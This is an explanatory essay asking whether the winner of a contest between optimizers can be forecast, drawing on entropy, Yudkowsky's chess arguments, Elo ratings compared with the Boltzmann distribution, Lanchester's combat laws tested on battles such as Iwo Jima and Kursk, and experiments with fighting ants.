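Flint also shows that an optimizer can become more robust in one respect and more fragile in another. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom unless a barrier blocks it. A capable robot designed to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. But changing one bit in the robot's memory might disable it or make it carry the ball uphill, and no comparably small change would sabotage a plain ball. An intelligent opponent would look for that bit, which an accident would rarely hit.

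A critical review posted beneath the essay notes that the definition is close to what mathematicians call an attractor, as Flint acknowledges. Its more serious objection is that the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds towards what it wants without being told in advance which one it is in. The review argues that a definition that doesn't require learning puts pandemics and runaway global warming in the same category as dangerous AI, though they call for very different solutions. The omission also matters for contests, because an opponent who learns can find disturbances that nobody has tried before.

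### Whether a gas qualifies

A gas spreading through a box is at best a very weak optimizer, although the ice cube analogy suggests that it should be a simple relative of an agent pursuing a goal. Flint considers the largest version of this case, the universe moving towards maximum entropy, and concludes that it isn't an optimizing system, or is at best "an extremely weak" one. Nearly all possible configurations are already at or near maximum entropy, so the target set is almost as large as the basin. Someone who wants the gas to spread out also has almost no optimization power, because it will spread without her.

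People who applied Flint's definition to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, ran into the same question. They had described death and high entropy as possible optimization targets, and a reader objected that there are too many ways of being dead for death to be a small target. They replied that they had meant one state, the empty board. They then noticed that if the empty board counts, so does every finite pattern, and they revised their account.

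I think Flint's argument excludes too much, because it also rules out the ball in the valley. When a one-kilogram ball comes to rest a metre lower down, friction has turned 9.8 joules into heat. At 300 K this raises entropy by 0.033 J/K, so microstates with the ball at the bottom outnumber those with it at the top by a factor of about e^(2.4 × 10²¹). The ball's target set is therefore also enormous if we count microstates. Flint gets a small one by counting only the ball's positions. If we describe the gas just as coarsely, by the share of its molecules in the left half of the box, that share also moves from anywhere between 0 and 100 percent to a very narrow range around 50, and it returns there if we push some of the molecules back.

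Whether the gas qualifies therefore depends on how we measure the size of a set, which was also the difficulty with "almost all paths". Another of Flint's ideas, retargetability, separates the cases better. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change would make it pursue a different target just as robustly. The robot is retargetable, and the gas and the ball are not. We can predict that ice will melt in hot water without considering any target, but a prediction about the robot can be completely wrong if one bit in its memory is different.

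### A second law for optimizers?

The ordinary second law doesn't predict which agent will win a contest, but Yudkowsky believes that capable minds also follow a simple and very general pattern. He expects any AI that can solve many new problems to value some outcomes more than others, estimate how likely its plans are to achieve them, and divide its limited resources accordingly. Economists and philosophers call the idealized version of this behavior expected utility maximization.

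In 2021, Yudkowsky debated the idea at length with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who asked what successful predictions had come from it. Yudkowsky answered that the predictions of such a simple idea look like common sense. For example, if a regulation blocks one way of earning money, someone who wants money will look for another. Ngo replied that deep theories usually give insight into unexpected areas. He added that people easily overrate how well an elegant theory fits data they already have, and that requiring advance predictions is the best protection against this.

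In another of their dialogues, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Yudkowsky counted GPT-3 as some evidence for a rival view of AI progress, because Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, seemed to have made "something like an advance prediction" of it. So Yudkowsky gives credit for advance predictions, even to people he disagrees with, but he rejects the idea that one can't be confident of anything without them.

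He also contrasted his argument with thermodynamics, and here too he did not claim the certainty of a physical law. He told Ngo that if the question were one of thermodynamics, he would say the other side was proposing a perpetual motion machine, and the debate would be over. Instead, he was reasoning from two main examples of powerful optimization, natural selection and human beings, and he cautioned that the future is hard to predict.

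One of Yudkowsky's defenders in the comments said that if he saw an engine beat the limit the second law sets on heat engines, he would suspect a hidden source of energy before he doubted thermodynamics. Another argued that the second law follows from more basic facts about physics and the early universe, so a critic has to find an error in the derivation. He thought critics of Yudkowsky's theory should do the same instead of asking for predictions. Ngo replied that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because people could defend grand theories linking AI to capitalism or to symbolic logic in the same way.

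Ngo is right about the burden of proof. Boltzmann stated his assumptions, and physicists can check his results by measuring heat. In the best-known theorem about expected utility, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways acts as though it is maximizing the average of some numerical value. But a consistent agent can still be weak. A beginner who always prefers winning to drawing and drawing to losing meets the theorem's conditions as well as a grandmaster does.

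Yudkowsky has a fair reply to part of this. He says that Newton's theory of gravity and probability theory are different kinds of idea, and that nobody refuses to use probability theory until it has led to the discovery of a planet. But someone then has to show that the theory suits the problem. Ngo compares applying expected utility to AI with applying fluid dynamics to the economy because money "flows". Several people in the discussion came to think that the useful question was how to tell whether a theory applies to a given case.

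Wentworth made a prediction that biologists could test. Many bacteria can turn one nutrient into another and back, but running the full cycle wastes energy. He predicted that a bacterium will shut off whichever direction it doesn't currently need. More generally, he expected that at any moment one could assign a value to each chemical in the cell such that the cell suppresses every reaction that lowers the total value. He hadn't looked up whether this was true. If biologists found a wasteful cycle, he would expect it to have a useful function they had missed, and if they looked for that function and found none, he would count that heavily against the theory. Ngo welcomed this as the kind of example he had wanted. Even if the prediction holds up, it concerns only waste inside a single cell, and a biologist couldn't use it to predict which of two competing strains will take over the dish.

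## Chess against a much stronger player

People can forecast a one-sided chess game without a general theory of optimizers. Someone who barely knows the rules can predict that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, will beat her, even though she can't predict his moves. Yudkowsky built an argument on this example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), seventeen years before he and Soares published the ice cube passage.

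He is too weak at chess to tell Kasparov's play from that of an ordinary grandmaster, whom he calls Mr. G. If someone asked him to guess either man's next move, he would name the best move he could find, so he would give the same answer for both. He says his belief that Kasparov is the better player is about how the game ends. A vast number of possible final positions are wins for Kasparov, and believing in Kasparov's skill means placing more probability on that class than on draws and wins for Mr. G. The belief is testable because a vast number of other final positions would count against it.

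"Kasparov wins" is a macrostate, and the final positions in which he has won are its microstates. But the forecast that he will win doesn't depend on the size of this macrostate. Nearly every checkmate by White has a mirror image, with the colours exchanged, in which Black gives mate, so the two sides have about the same number of winning positions. A forecaster who only counted positions would give a beginner an even chance against Kasparov in any game that wasn't drawn.

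When one reader suggested beneath the essay that nature optimizes for entropy, another gave much the same answer as Flint: someone who is 99.9999 percent sure of a class containing 99.9999 percent of all states knows nothing. Our confidence that ice will melt matches the share of microstates in which it has melted, whereas our confidence in Kasparov far exceeds the share of positions that are wins for him. (Optimization power measures the same kind of excess after the game is over.)

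Yudkowsky bases the prediction on knowledge about the player. Suppose a friend drives him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. He doesn't need to know where they started, but he does need to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city. The last condition depends on the city as well as the friend, so someone who drives very well at home may do poorly in a foreign city.

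### Two opponents who seem to play alike

In *Expected Creative Surprises*, a companion essay from the same month, Yudkowsky imagines assigning a probability to each move Kasparov might make in a chess position. A computer then picks a move at random according to those probabilities. On every turn, Yudkowsky's prediction for the computer's move is identical to his prediction for Kasparov's, yet he expects to beat the computer easily and lose badly to Kasparov.

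Suppose, for example, that on each turn Yudkowsky gives a total probability of 5 percent to moves that look dreadful to him. The machine then has an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of playing at least one of them in a forty-move game, and most of them will be as bad as they look. Kasparov also plays moves that look dreadful to Yudkowsky, but usually because he has seen something that makes them good. A surprising move is therefore good news for Yudkowsky if the machine plays it but bad news if Kasparov does.

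A commenter added an opponent who picks legal moves at random. This opponent is even harder to predict than Kasparov, yet anyone who knows how to play can be confident of beating it. So we can't infer who will win from how unpredictable an opponent is. Another commenter proposed a machine that draws its moves from Kasparov's probabilities for what he would play, and expected it to crush both Yudkowsky and the first machine. Both machines choose at random, but the second uses a better player's probabilities.

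Yudkowsky and Soares use Stockfish 17 to make the argument on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A philosopher might object that the rules of chess are fully known and the result follows from the moves, so a belief about the result can't contain more than one's beliefs about the moves. They answer that the rules fix a structure of possible games too large for anyone, including Stockfish, to work out completely. A stronger player knows more about that structure. When Stockfish makes a move that seems bad to you, the most likely explanation is that you have missed a consequence of the rules, which is a reason to lower your estimate of your own chances.

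The analogy explains how a forecast of a game's outcome can be reasonable even when we can't predict the moves, but it assumes that Stockfish knows more than its opponent. For chess, the evidence for that assumption comes from watching Stockfish play.

### Is chess the opposite of a gas?

A writer on LessWrong turned this contrast into symbols and argued that chess is the opposite of an ideal gas, a simplified gas whose molecules affect one another only when they collide. Suppose an observer has seen the states x₀ to xₖ, which may be chess positions or arrangements of molecules. She has two sets of beliefs:

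- P₁(xₖ₊₁ | x₀…xₖ) is the probability she gives to each possible next state.
- Pₙ(xₖ₊₁…xₖ₊ₙ | x₀…xₖ) is the probability she gives to each possible sequence of the next n states.

To build a long forecast from short ones, she multiplies the probabilities of the successive steps:

(ΠₙP₁)(xₖ₊₁…xₖ₊ₙ | x₀…xₖ) = P₁(xₖ₊₁ | x₀…xₖ) × … × P₁(xₖ₊ₙ | x₀…xₖ₊ₙ₋₁).

To get from long sequences back to a one-step forecast, ΣₙPₙ, she takes each possible next state and adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that start with it.

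If an observer could see every logical consequence of her beliefs, the two methods would agree, so that ΠₙP₁ = Pₙ and ΣₙPₙ = P₁. Real observers can't do all the sums. Multiplying along one chess game is easy, but with 37 legal moves at every turn, even ten moves give about five quadrillion sequences to add up. She may therefore know from the players' ratings that Kasparov will probably win, but be unable to work out which next move this favours. Her long forecast Pₙ is then better than the chained forecast ΠₙP₁, and her one-step forecast P₁ is worse than the ΣₙPₙ she can't calculate. The LessWrong writer takes her ability to predict outcomes better than actions as a sign that she is dealing with an intelligence.

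The order is reversed for a gas whose microstate she knows. The rule for collisions is almost exact, so she can predict the molecules' positions better by simulating collisions one by one than by using the thermodynamic model. She uses the thermodynamic model only because a real gas has too many collisions to simulate.

Commenters raised three objections. A physicist pointed out that a simulation follows one particular history, while the thermodynamic model gives the probability of each microstate, so they contain different kinds of information. He added that these probabilities often take a huge amount of computation to calculate, even for a molecule of a few atoms. The LessWrong writer replied that he had in mind a gas whose microstate someone knew fairly precisely, and admitted that this was unrealistic.

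Another commenter thought the contrast came from the observer's information. We have a nearly exact rule for collisions but none for chess players. If we had the source code of both players, we could simulate the game and predict the winner better than any rating does. By the LessWrong writer's test, the players would then stop showing signs of intelligence, even though they would play as well as before. In that respect, the test measures the observer's knowledge rather than the players' ability. Kenneth Regan (2024), a computer scientist, has a model that comes closer to such a rule for human players. It gives each legal move a probability based on the value that strong chess programs assign to it, so it can draw on better chess judgment than the observer's own.

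The third objection is that the analogy compares two different tasks, predicting the exact microstate of a gas and predicting only the winner of a chess game. The LessWrong writer agreed that this made the analogy imperfect. He suggested comparing the gas with a mixed model that scores a whole chess game by how plausible each move is and by whether the higher-rated player won.

A simulation of melting ice can get every collision slightly wrong and still predict the right macrostate. The molecules soon end up in the wrong places, but the ice still melts, because the errors only replace one ordinary microstate with another. In chess, an observer's errors about a stronger player's moves can bias the predicted result, because they mostly favour the opponent. When Kasparov departs from her guess, he has usually found a better move, so a game predicted from a chain of her guesses shows him playing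 worse than he would.

### Coins, pinball and a thermostat

Yudkowsky calls it remarkable that anyone can know an outcome without knowing the steps. Readers answered with three everyday examples, each of which works for a different reason.

Nobody can predict any one toss of a fair coin, but in 10,000 tosses the number of heads will fall between 4,850 and 5,150 about 99.7 percent of the time. This forecast works by averaging, because the random deviations of independent tosses mostly cancel.

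The second is pinball. One reader asked whether gravity was "really such a genius", given that we can't predict how the ball will bounce off the bumpers but still know that it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Others replied that the ball may get stuck on the way, and that gravity never takes water over a small rise to reach a longer drop on the other side. A chess player does something similar to crossing that rise when she sacrifices her queen to force checkmate.

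Richard Kennaway offered the third case, a thermostat. If he sets it to 20 °C, he can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. He finds nothing mysterious in this, because the thermostat switches the heating on or off according to the temperature. We can predict a result without predicting the actions that lead to it when something controls those actions to produce that result.

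The cases come apart when someone interferes:

| Case | Interference | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Someone turns 500 tails to heads after the tossing | The total stays 500 too high |
| Pinball | Someone puts a cup under the ball | The ball stays in the cup |
| Thermostat | Someone opens a window | The heating runs for longer |
| Chess | The opponent blocks an attack | The stronger player attacks elsewhere |

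Chess is closest to the thermostat, because the stronger player chooses each move in response to the position. A single thermostat has no opponent, so suppose a well-insulated room has two, one running a heater until the room reaches 24 °C and the other running a cooler until it falls to 18 °C. With a 3-kilowatt heater and a cooler that removes 2 kilowatts, the room ends up at 24 °C. If we swap the two figures, it ends up at 18 °C. Even if we know that both devices use feedback and what their targets are, we can't predict which temperature the room will end up at without knowing their relative power.

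Averaging also helps make chess results predictable. Suppose a stronger player gains an average of a tenth of a pawn per move, and chance independently adds or subtracts about half a pawn each time. After four moves she is ahead with a probability of about 66 percent, and after forty moves, about 90 percent. Her average lead grows in proportion to the number of moves, but the noise grows only with the square root of that number. Averaging makes her small advantage reliable, but the advantage itself comes from her choice of moves.

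A heater's relative power is printed on its label. Kennaway concedes that we know almost nothing about how Kasparov wins, and bases the forecast on Kasparov's track record.

### Ratings and the Boltzmann distribution

Chess players summarize their track records with a rating system devised by Arpad Elo, a physics professor. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score is

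E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A lead of 400 rating points gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, which *ArtifactArena* (2026), a tournament between artifacts designed by AI models, describes as odds of 10 to 1. A player could also average 0.91 with 82 wins and 18 draws in 100 games, so the expected score isn't quite the same as a 91 percent chance of winning.

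Physicists use a formula of the same shape. Take a small system with two states, of energies E₁ and E₂, in surroundings at temperature T. The Boltzmann distribution gives the probability of finding it in state 1 as

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(E₂ − E₁)/kT)).

The Elo formula for expected score and the Boltzmann formula for a two-state system are both logistic curves. Since 10^(D/400) is about e^(D/174), where D is the rating lead, the lead corresponds to the energy difference and 174 points correspond to kT. A 400-point lead therefore corresponds to an energy difference of 2.3 kT.

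In the physics formula, the odds are a ratio of microstate counts. When the system drops from state 2 to state 1, it releases energy E₂ − E₁ into the surroundings. By the same rule as for the ice, this multiplies the number of microstates available to the surroundings by e^((E₂ − E₁)/kT). If the energy difference is 2.3 kT, there are ten times as many microstates with the system in state 1 as in state 2, so the odds are 10 to 1 in favor of state 1.

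The odds in a chess game depend on who is playing, but the rules allow the same games for every pair of players. Odds of 10 to 1 therefore don't mean that ten times as many possible games are wins for the favourite. We could weight each game by how likely these two players are to play it, but the weighted count would then just be the forecast we were trying to explain.

The logistic curve is not evidence of a hidden count either, because many unrelated assumptions lead to it. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty derivations of the curve. Bradley-Terry is statisticians' name for the formula behind Elo ratings. One derivation assumes only that odds multiply. If Ann is a 3-to-1 favourite over Bob, and Bob is a 2-to-1 favourite over Cara, then Ann is a 6-to-1 favourite over Cara. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication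 into addition, so Ann's 191-point Elo lead over Bob and Bob's 120-point lead over Cara add up to a 311-point lead for Ann over Cara.

Another of their derivations uses a sudden-death play-off. Suppose two football teams, which score 80 percent and 60 percent of their penalties, take them in pairs until one team scores and the other misses. In any round, the better team wins with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and loses with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Its odds of winning the play-off are therefore 8 to 3, which is the ratio of the two teams' odds of scoring a penalty, in agreement with the formula.

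One derivation of chess ratings uses a method that Jaynes championed in statistical mechanics. Among the win probabilities that give each player an expected number of wins equal to the actual number, it chooses those with the greatest information entropy. Because the calculation has to match past results, it can't produce a rating for anyone who hasn't played.

A physicist can measure an energy difference and a temperature to work out the odds for a two-state system before observing it, but nobody can work out a chess rating from the rules and a description of the player. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) proves that Elo's method estimates players' true ratings about as fast as the best alternatives, but the estimates come from match results, which are assumed to follow the formula.

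### What one number leaves out

Yudkowsky defends ratings in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a comic story about a club player named Mr. Humman. Humman thinks he has a 40 percent chance against a visiting International Master. Tessa, another character, points out that he would need a rating of 2330 to have that chance against someone rated 2400. Humman objects that no single number can describe a player, since one player is better at forks and another at skewers.

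Tessa agrees that nobody has a number inside their head. In her account, each player has some probability of making each legal move in every position. If we compare two players position by position, most of the differences favour the stronger one, though some favour the weaker. The rating works because someone who usually beats Bob will usually beat the people Bob beats. She says this didn't have to be true, and that we know it from results.

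The rating formula can give wrong forecasts when results form a cycle. Suppose Ann always beats Bob, Bob always beats Cara, and Cara always beats Ann, and each pair plays equally often. Everyone wins half of their games, so all three get the same rating, and the formula predicts an even contest for every pair. Hamilton and colleagues prove that the model can't detect such a cycle, because it uses only each player's total wins and the list of who played whom. Chess has few cycles among players of very different strength. But a highly rated player can still have a rare weakness that ordinary opponents never find, as happened with programs that play Go.

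*Optimal Dimensionality Reduction of Complex Dynamics* (Krivov, 2011) comes closer to a statistical mechanics of chess than any other work discussed here. Krivov had the program GNU Chess play against itself, took 10,000 games that ended in a win, and modelled each as a particle wandering over a landscape with a barrier on either side. Once the particle crosses White's barrier, White is very unlikely to lose. The barriers differ in height by about 0.4 kT, which gives White a 60 percent chance of winning under the two-state Boltzmann formula. White won 59 percent of the games.

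Krivov calculated the barrier heights from how often the games crossed each point on the landscape. They describe this program playing itself, so a different pair of players would need a new landscape. He also tried the method on Kasparov's 1999 win over Veselin Topalov, where it put Kasparov's chances at 70 percent after 23 moves. Kasparov then sacrificed a rook, the kind of move that makes a stronger player hard to predict. Krivov couldn't analyse the next fifteen moves because his way of scoring positions couldn't handle them.

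### Very large gaps

The forecast that interests Yudkowsky and Soares is about a very large gap in ability, where ratings are least informative. Some statisticians replace the logistic curve with a normal curve, which assumes that each player's performance varies around an average in the familiar bell shape. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two usually fit results about equally well. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) says that statisticians typically prefer the logistic curve because it is easier to work with and its heavier tails fit real data better. Here is the weaker player's expected score under each, taking 200 points as the usual variation in each player's performance for the normal curve:

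| Rating gap | Logistic curve | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.0% | 36.2% |
| 200 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 400 | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 800 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.3 trillion |

The two curves are hard to tell apart using games between fairly close players, but they differ by a factor of more than ten million at a gap of 2,000 points. A forecast for a gap that large therefore depends on which curve the forecaster chooses. Predictions about the ice cube don't have this problem, because physicists can measure the heat and the temperature for the whole ten grams.

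Rating conventions also matter more when the rating gap is large. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, calls its rating scale "an arbitrary one" in its regulations. Its table gives the favourite an expected score of 0.92 at a gap of 400 points, according to Chess Daily News, while the logistic formula gives 0.91. Until October 2025, FIDE also treated any larger gap as 400 points, so a top player gained 0.8 rating points for beating a very weak opponent. ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, gained nine rating points by winning eleven games in weak tournaments, where his strongest opponent was rated 2250.

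FIDE then began using the full rating gap for players rated above 2650. Under the new rule, a favourite who leads by more than 735 points has an expected score of 100 percent and gains no rating points by winning (*FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'*, 2025). The 100 percent is a rounding convention, and the logistic formula would still give the weaker player an expected score of 1.4 percent at that gap.

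A perfect record doesn't show how much stronger the winner is. In its regulations, FIDE calls the rating difference "necessarily indeterminate" when one side has won every game, and enters it as 800 points for convenience. A player with a 97 percent chance of winning each game and a 3 percent chance of losing it will win 100 in a row about 5 percent of the time, so even a streak that long can't rule out a 3 percent chance of losing the next game. *ArtifactArena* gets finite ratings for unbeaten competitors by assuming in advance that ratings have a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 800.

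The record also applies only to the kind of game that produced it. FIDE keeps separate ratings for slow, rapid and blitz chess because some players weaken more than others when they have less time. All three have the same pieces and legal moves, and none lets a player win by disabling the opponent. Someone forecasting a contest between humanity and a superintelligence has no past games between them, and no agreed rules under which to collect any.

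## Battles predicted from the size of each side

A forecaster with no record of past contests can still count what each side has before a fight. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester tried to predict battles this way in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), and M. Osipov had published similar equations in a Russian military journal a year earlier. Lanchester's laws describe a battle with four numbers, two for each side: how many fighters it has left and how quickly one of them puts enemies out of action. Like the macrostate "melted", this description is coarse, and it leaves out where each fighter is standing.

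### The square law and the linear law

Suppose two groups of riflemen face each other on open ground, and everyone can shoot at everyone on the other side. Side X has x soldiers left and side Y has y. If each Y soldier hits an average of a enemies an hour, and each X soldier hits b, then

dx/dt = −ay and dy/dt = −bx.

Each side's losses are proportional to the other side's numbers. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dx/dy = ay/(bx), or bx dx = ay dy. Integrating both sides gives

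bx² − ay² = constant.

If this quantity starts positive, it stays positive, so Y runs out of soldiers first. This is the square law. As *A Monte Carlo Model of Lanchester's Square Law* puts it, a force's overall effectiveness is the average effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number.

If 100 soldiers fight 70 of equal quality, a equals b and the larger side finishes with √(100² − 70²) = √5,100, or about 71, soldiers. It loses about 29 soldiers while killing 70, because its advantage grows as the battle goes on.

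In a narrow passage where soldiers can only fight one to one, the spare soldiers have to wait. Each duel between equals is as likely to kill one as the other, so both sides lose soldiers at the same rate, and 30 of the 100 remain when the 70 are dead. This is the linear law, which also covers unaimed fire into an area, where a larger group takes more hits because it offers more targets. The equations for unaimed fire are dx/dt = −axy and dy/dt = −bxy, and bx − ay stays constant.

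| 100 soldiers against 70 | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors if quality is equal | 71 | 30 |
| Survivors if the 70 arrive as two groups of 35 | 87 | 30 |
| How much better each of the 70 must be for an even fight | 2.04 times | 1.43 times |

The second row illustrates the classic argument for concentrating one's forces. Under the square law, a commander who fights the enemy's two halves one at a time loses 16 fewer soldiers than one who fights them together, with the same number and quality of troops. Even in this simple model, the result depends on a decision that isn't reflected in the starting numbers.

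The square law also means that a side outnumbered ten to one needs fighters a hundred times as effective to have an even chance. To apply the law to a superintelligence, someone would have to decide whether one "unit" is a running copy, a robot or a data center, and then work out how much damage each unit could do.

### Soldiers as molecules

Lanchester's equations treat an army the way a physicist treats a gas. They assume that units on a side are interchangeable, every unit is equally exposed to the enemy, and nobody changes behavior during the fight. These assumptions work well for water molecules, which are identical, mix by random motion, and collide in the same way whatever is happening to their neighbors. But soldiers differ in skill and hide behind walls, and an army usually retreats or surrenders long before its last soldier falls.

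If the assumptions do hold, large numbers make a battle more predictable, as averaging over many molecules does for a gas. Suppose chance decides which side takes each casualty, with the odds set by the two sides' current numbers. The smaller side then wins about 10 percent of battles when 7 soldiers face 10, but only about one in 30,000 when 70 face 100. As with the gas, this holds only if the events are independent, so it can fail when one ambush kills dozens at once.

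### Iwo Jima

In *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, Engel (1954) applied the square law to the American capture of Iwo Jima in February and March 1945. He had daily American casualty figures and knew that 54,000 American troops landed at the start, followed by 6,000 and then 13,000 more within the first week. For the Japanese, he knew only that they started with 21,500 troops and had almost none left after 36 days. He calculated that each Japanese soldier put 0.0544 Americans out of action per day and each American 0.0106 Japanese, which made each defender about five times as effective as each attacker.

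Engel judged by eye that his curve matched the recorded number of Americans in action. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (Stymfal, 2022) measured the match using R², the share of the variation a model accounts for, and got 0.9937 out of a possible 1. *Some Comments on Engel's “A Verification of Lanchester's Law”* (Samz) had already shown that the square law also closely fits a revised version of the data.

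This evidence is weaker than it looks. Stymfal tried other laws on the same data, running the models billions of times with different settings. The linear law scored 0.90. A logarithmic law, under which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers, scored 0.94, and a wide range of laws in between scored above 0.99. Nobody recorded the daily Japanese losses, so the Japanese half of the fit comes from the equations. The American half compares running totals, which change smoothly and hide errors in the daily losses. The square law also assumes the defenders' effectiveness stays constant, but when Stymfal calculated it separately for each day, it varied widely and tended to fall.

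Engel also took both effectiveness figures from the casualties in the battle he was explaining. Before the landing, a forecaster might have assumed that the two sides were equally effective and treated all 73,000 Americans as present from the start. The square law would then have given her √(73,000² − 21,500²), or about 69,800 survivors, which means about 3,200 casualties. The real figure was around 20,000. She would have predicted the right winner, but she could have done that just by comparing the sizes of the two forces.

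### The Ardennes and Kursk

Few battles have daily records for both sides. Two that do are the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45 and the 1943 Battle of Kursk between Germany and the Soviet Union. The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) reports that Lanchester's equations failed when analysts tested them on these two battles.

Analysts have disagreed about which law fits the data from the Ardennes campaign. Bracken, in *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign* (1995), combined troops, tanks, armored personnel carriers and artillery into one measure of strength and found support for the linear law over ten days of the campaign. Fricker, in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), used the whole campaign, added air sorties, and concluded that neither the linear law nor the square law fits. In his best model, a side's losses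 depend on its own strength and not on the enemy's.

Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, explained the disagreement. Many versions of the equations fit these battles about equally well, so small differences in method decide which one comes out ahead. None of the basic laws fits particularly well. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, collected the R² values for Kursk:

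| What the analysts fitted | Square law | Linear law | Logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole force | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Only troops fighting that day | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Troops fighting, with the battle split into four phases | about 0.8 | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |

The second and third rows come from Lucas and Dinges, in *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations* (2004). Their phases are based on what the Germans were doing, such as attacking prepared defenses or withdrawing. The Lanchester model's score improves to 0.8 in the last row, but Lucas and Dinges got the same score from a model that left out the size of each side and used each phase's average losses as its estimate. Once they knew the kind of fighting, the size of each side added almost nothing.

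In their own test on the Kursk data, Pincombe and colleagues found that the Soviets suffered relatively heavier losses on days when they were relatively more numerous, with a correlation of 0.70. Under the square law, their losses should have been relatively lighter on those days.

One possible explanation is that commanders send more troops where they expect harder fighting. Similarly, larger fires attract more fire engines, so the number of engines rises with the damage even though the engines don't cause it. Pincombe and colleagues agree that commanders match forces to threats, but doubt that this explains the whole pattern. Physicists don't have this problem with a gas, because molecules don't move according to what they expect to happen.

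They also found that, for most of the battle, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day was unrelated to the number of German soldiers fighting. The weight of that ammunition multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers correlated closely with Soviet losses (0.89). The linear law may therefore describe the effect of the bullets fired, but the number of soldiers is a poor predictor of how many bullets they will fire.

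Other evidence also counts against the square law. Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, found that the law does not fit the Inchon-Seoul campaign of the Korean War if effectiveness is assumed to be constant. Johnson (1989) analyzed mock battles at the US Army's National Training Center and leaned towards an exponential law. The Dupuy Institute compared the ratio of forces with the ratio of losses in hundreds of battles since 1600 and found mostly noise. The results hardly changed after 1900, although Lanchester thought that the square law applied because of modern long-range weapons.

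Later models add detail. For example, *Fitting Heterogeneous Lanchester Models on the Kursk Campaign* (2019, revised in 2024) attributes tank losses to artillery as well as to enemy tanks. Each extra term adds a number to adjust, so it can easily improve the fit to one battle. To show that the extra terms help with forecasting, someone would have to fit the numbers to one battle and then use them to predict another.

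### Ants in a dish

Researchers who study ants have predicted battles from the size of each side, because they can stage as many as they like. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* (Santarlasci, Martelloni and colleagues, 2014) treats single ants as atoms and clusters of fighting ants as molecules in a "well-stirred" chemical reaction, with no strategy. It models fights between *Lasius paralienus*, which is better at duels, and the invasive *Lasius neglectus*, which gangs up on its opponents. In the fitted model, three *neglectus* attacking together kill an opponent at about 160 times the rate of one alone.

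They set the model's death rates using battles of ten against ten, then compared its predictions with battles in which five *paralienus* faced between ten and fifteen *neglectus*. The predictions were mostly good. In the model, a line separates the starting numbers that lead to a win for one species from those that lead to a win for the other. In two sets of battles that began near this line, the numbers of surviving ants drifted across it, possibly because attackers crowding round one ant got in each other's way. One extra ant near the line seemed to make a large difference. After five hours, an average of 3.4 *neglectus* were still alive in battles that began with 13 of them, compared with 10.6 in battles that began with 14. There were only five battles at each size, so some of this difference may be luck.

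*Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* (Lymbery, Webber and Didham, 2023) tested a prediction that biologists had made thirty years earlier. They predicted that obstacles should help a small army of strong fighters, because open ground lets a larger army surround its enemies, while obstacles force its soldiers to fight a few at a time. Lymbery and colleagues first staged battles in the video game *Age of Empires II*, whose programmers had not built in Lanchester's laws. According to *Ant warfare*, their summary of the research, a small force of strong knights could beat up to 50 weaker swordsmen on open ground, but nine knights could beat up to 70 when water channelled the attackers.

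They then put 20 large Australian meat ants in a container with up to 200 small Argentine ants. A meat ant always beats an Argentine ant one on one. Fewer meat ants died when the researchers had glued narrow wooden strips to the floor than when it was bare. This confirms the direction of the effect, which the researchers predicted before the experiment, whereas the Iwo Jima model was fitted after the battle. The experiment doesn't show that anyone can calculate the number of deaths from the number of ants. The strips also changed the result without changing either side, so a forecaster needs to know the terrain as well as the numbers.

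*Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* reviews the quantitative studies of fights between animal groups and finds that larger groups usually win. Vervet monkeys are an exception, apparently because larger groups spread out more and coordinate less well. Green, Thompson and Cant (2022), in *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success*, analyzed 19 years of fights between groups of wild banded mongooses. The two strongest influences on victory were the number of males and the age of the oldest male. His age, which a model of interchangeable mongooses would omit, may matter because he had the most experience of fighting.

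### How an army uses its troops

Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, argues in his book *Military Power* (2004) that how an army uses its forces can matter more than how many it has. Since about the First World War, firepower has been so deadly that troops who stay in the open in large groups don't survive for long. Armies that have learned to disperse, use cover and concealment, and move in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy from shooting back are far harder to hit. Biddle calls these methods the "modern system".

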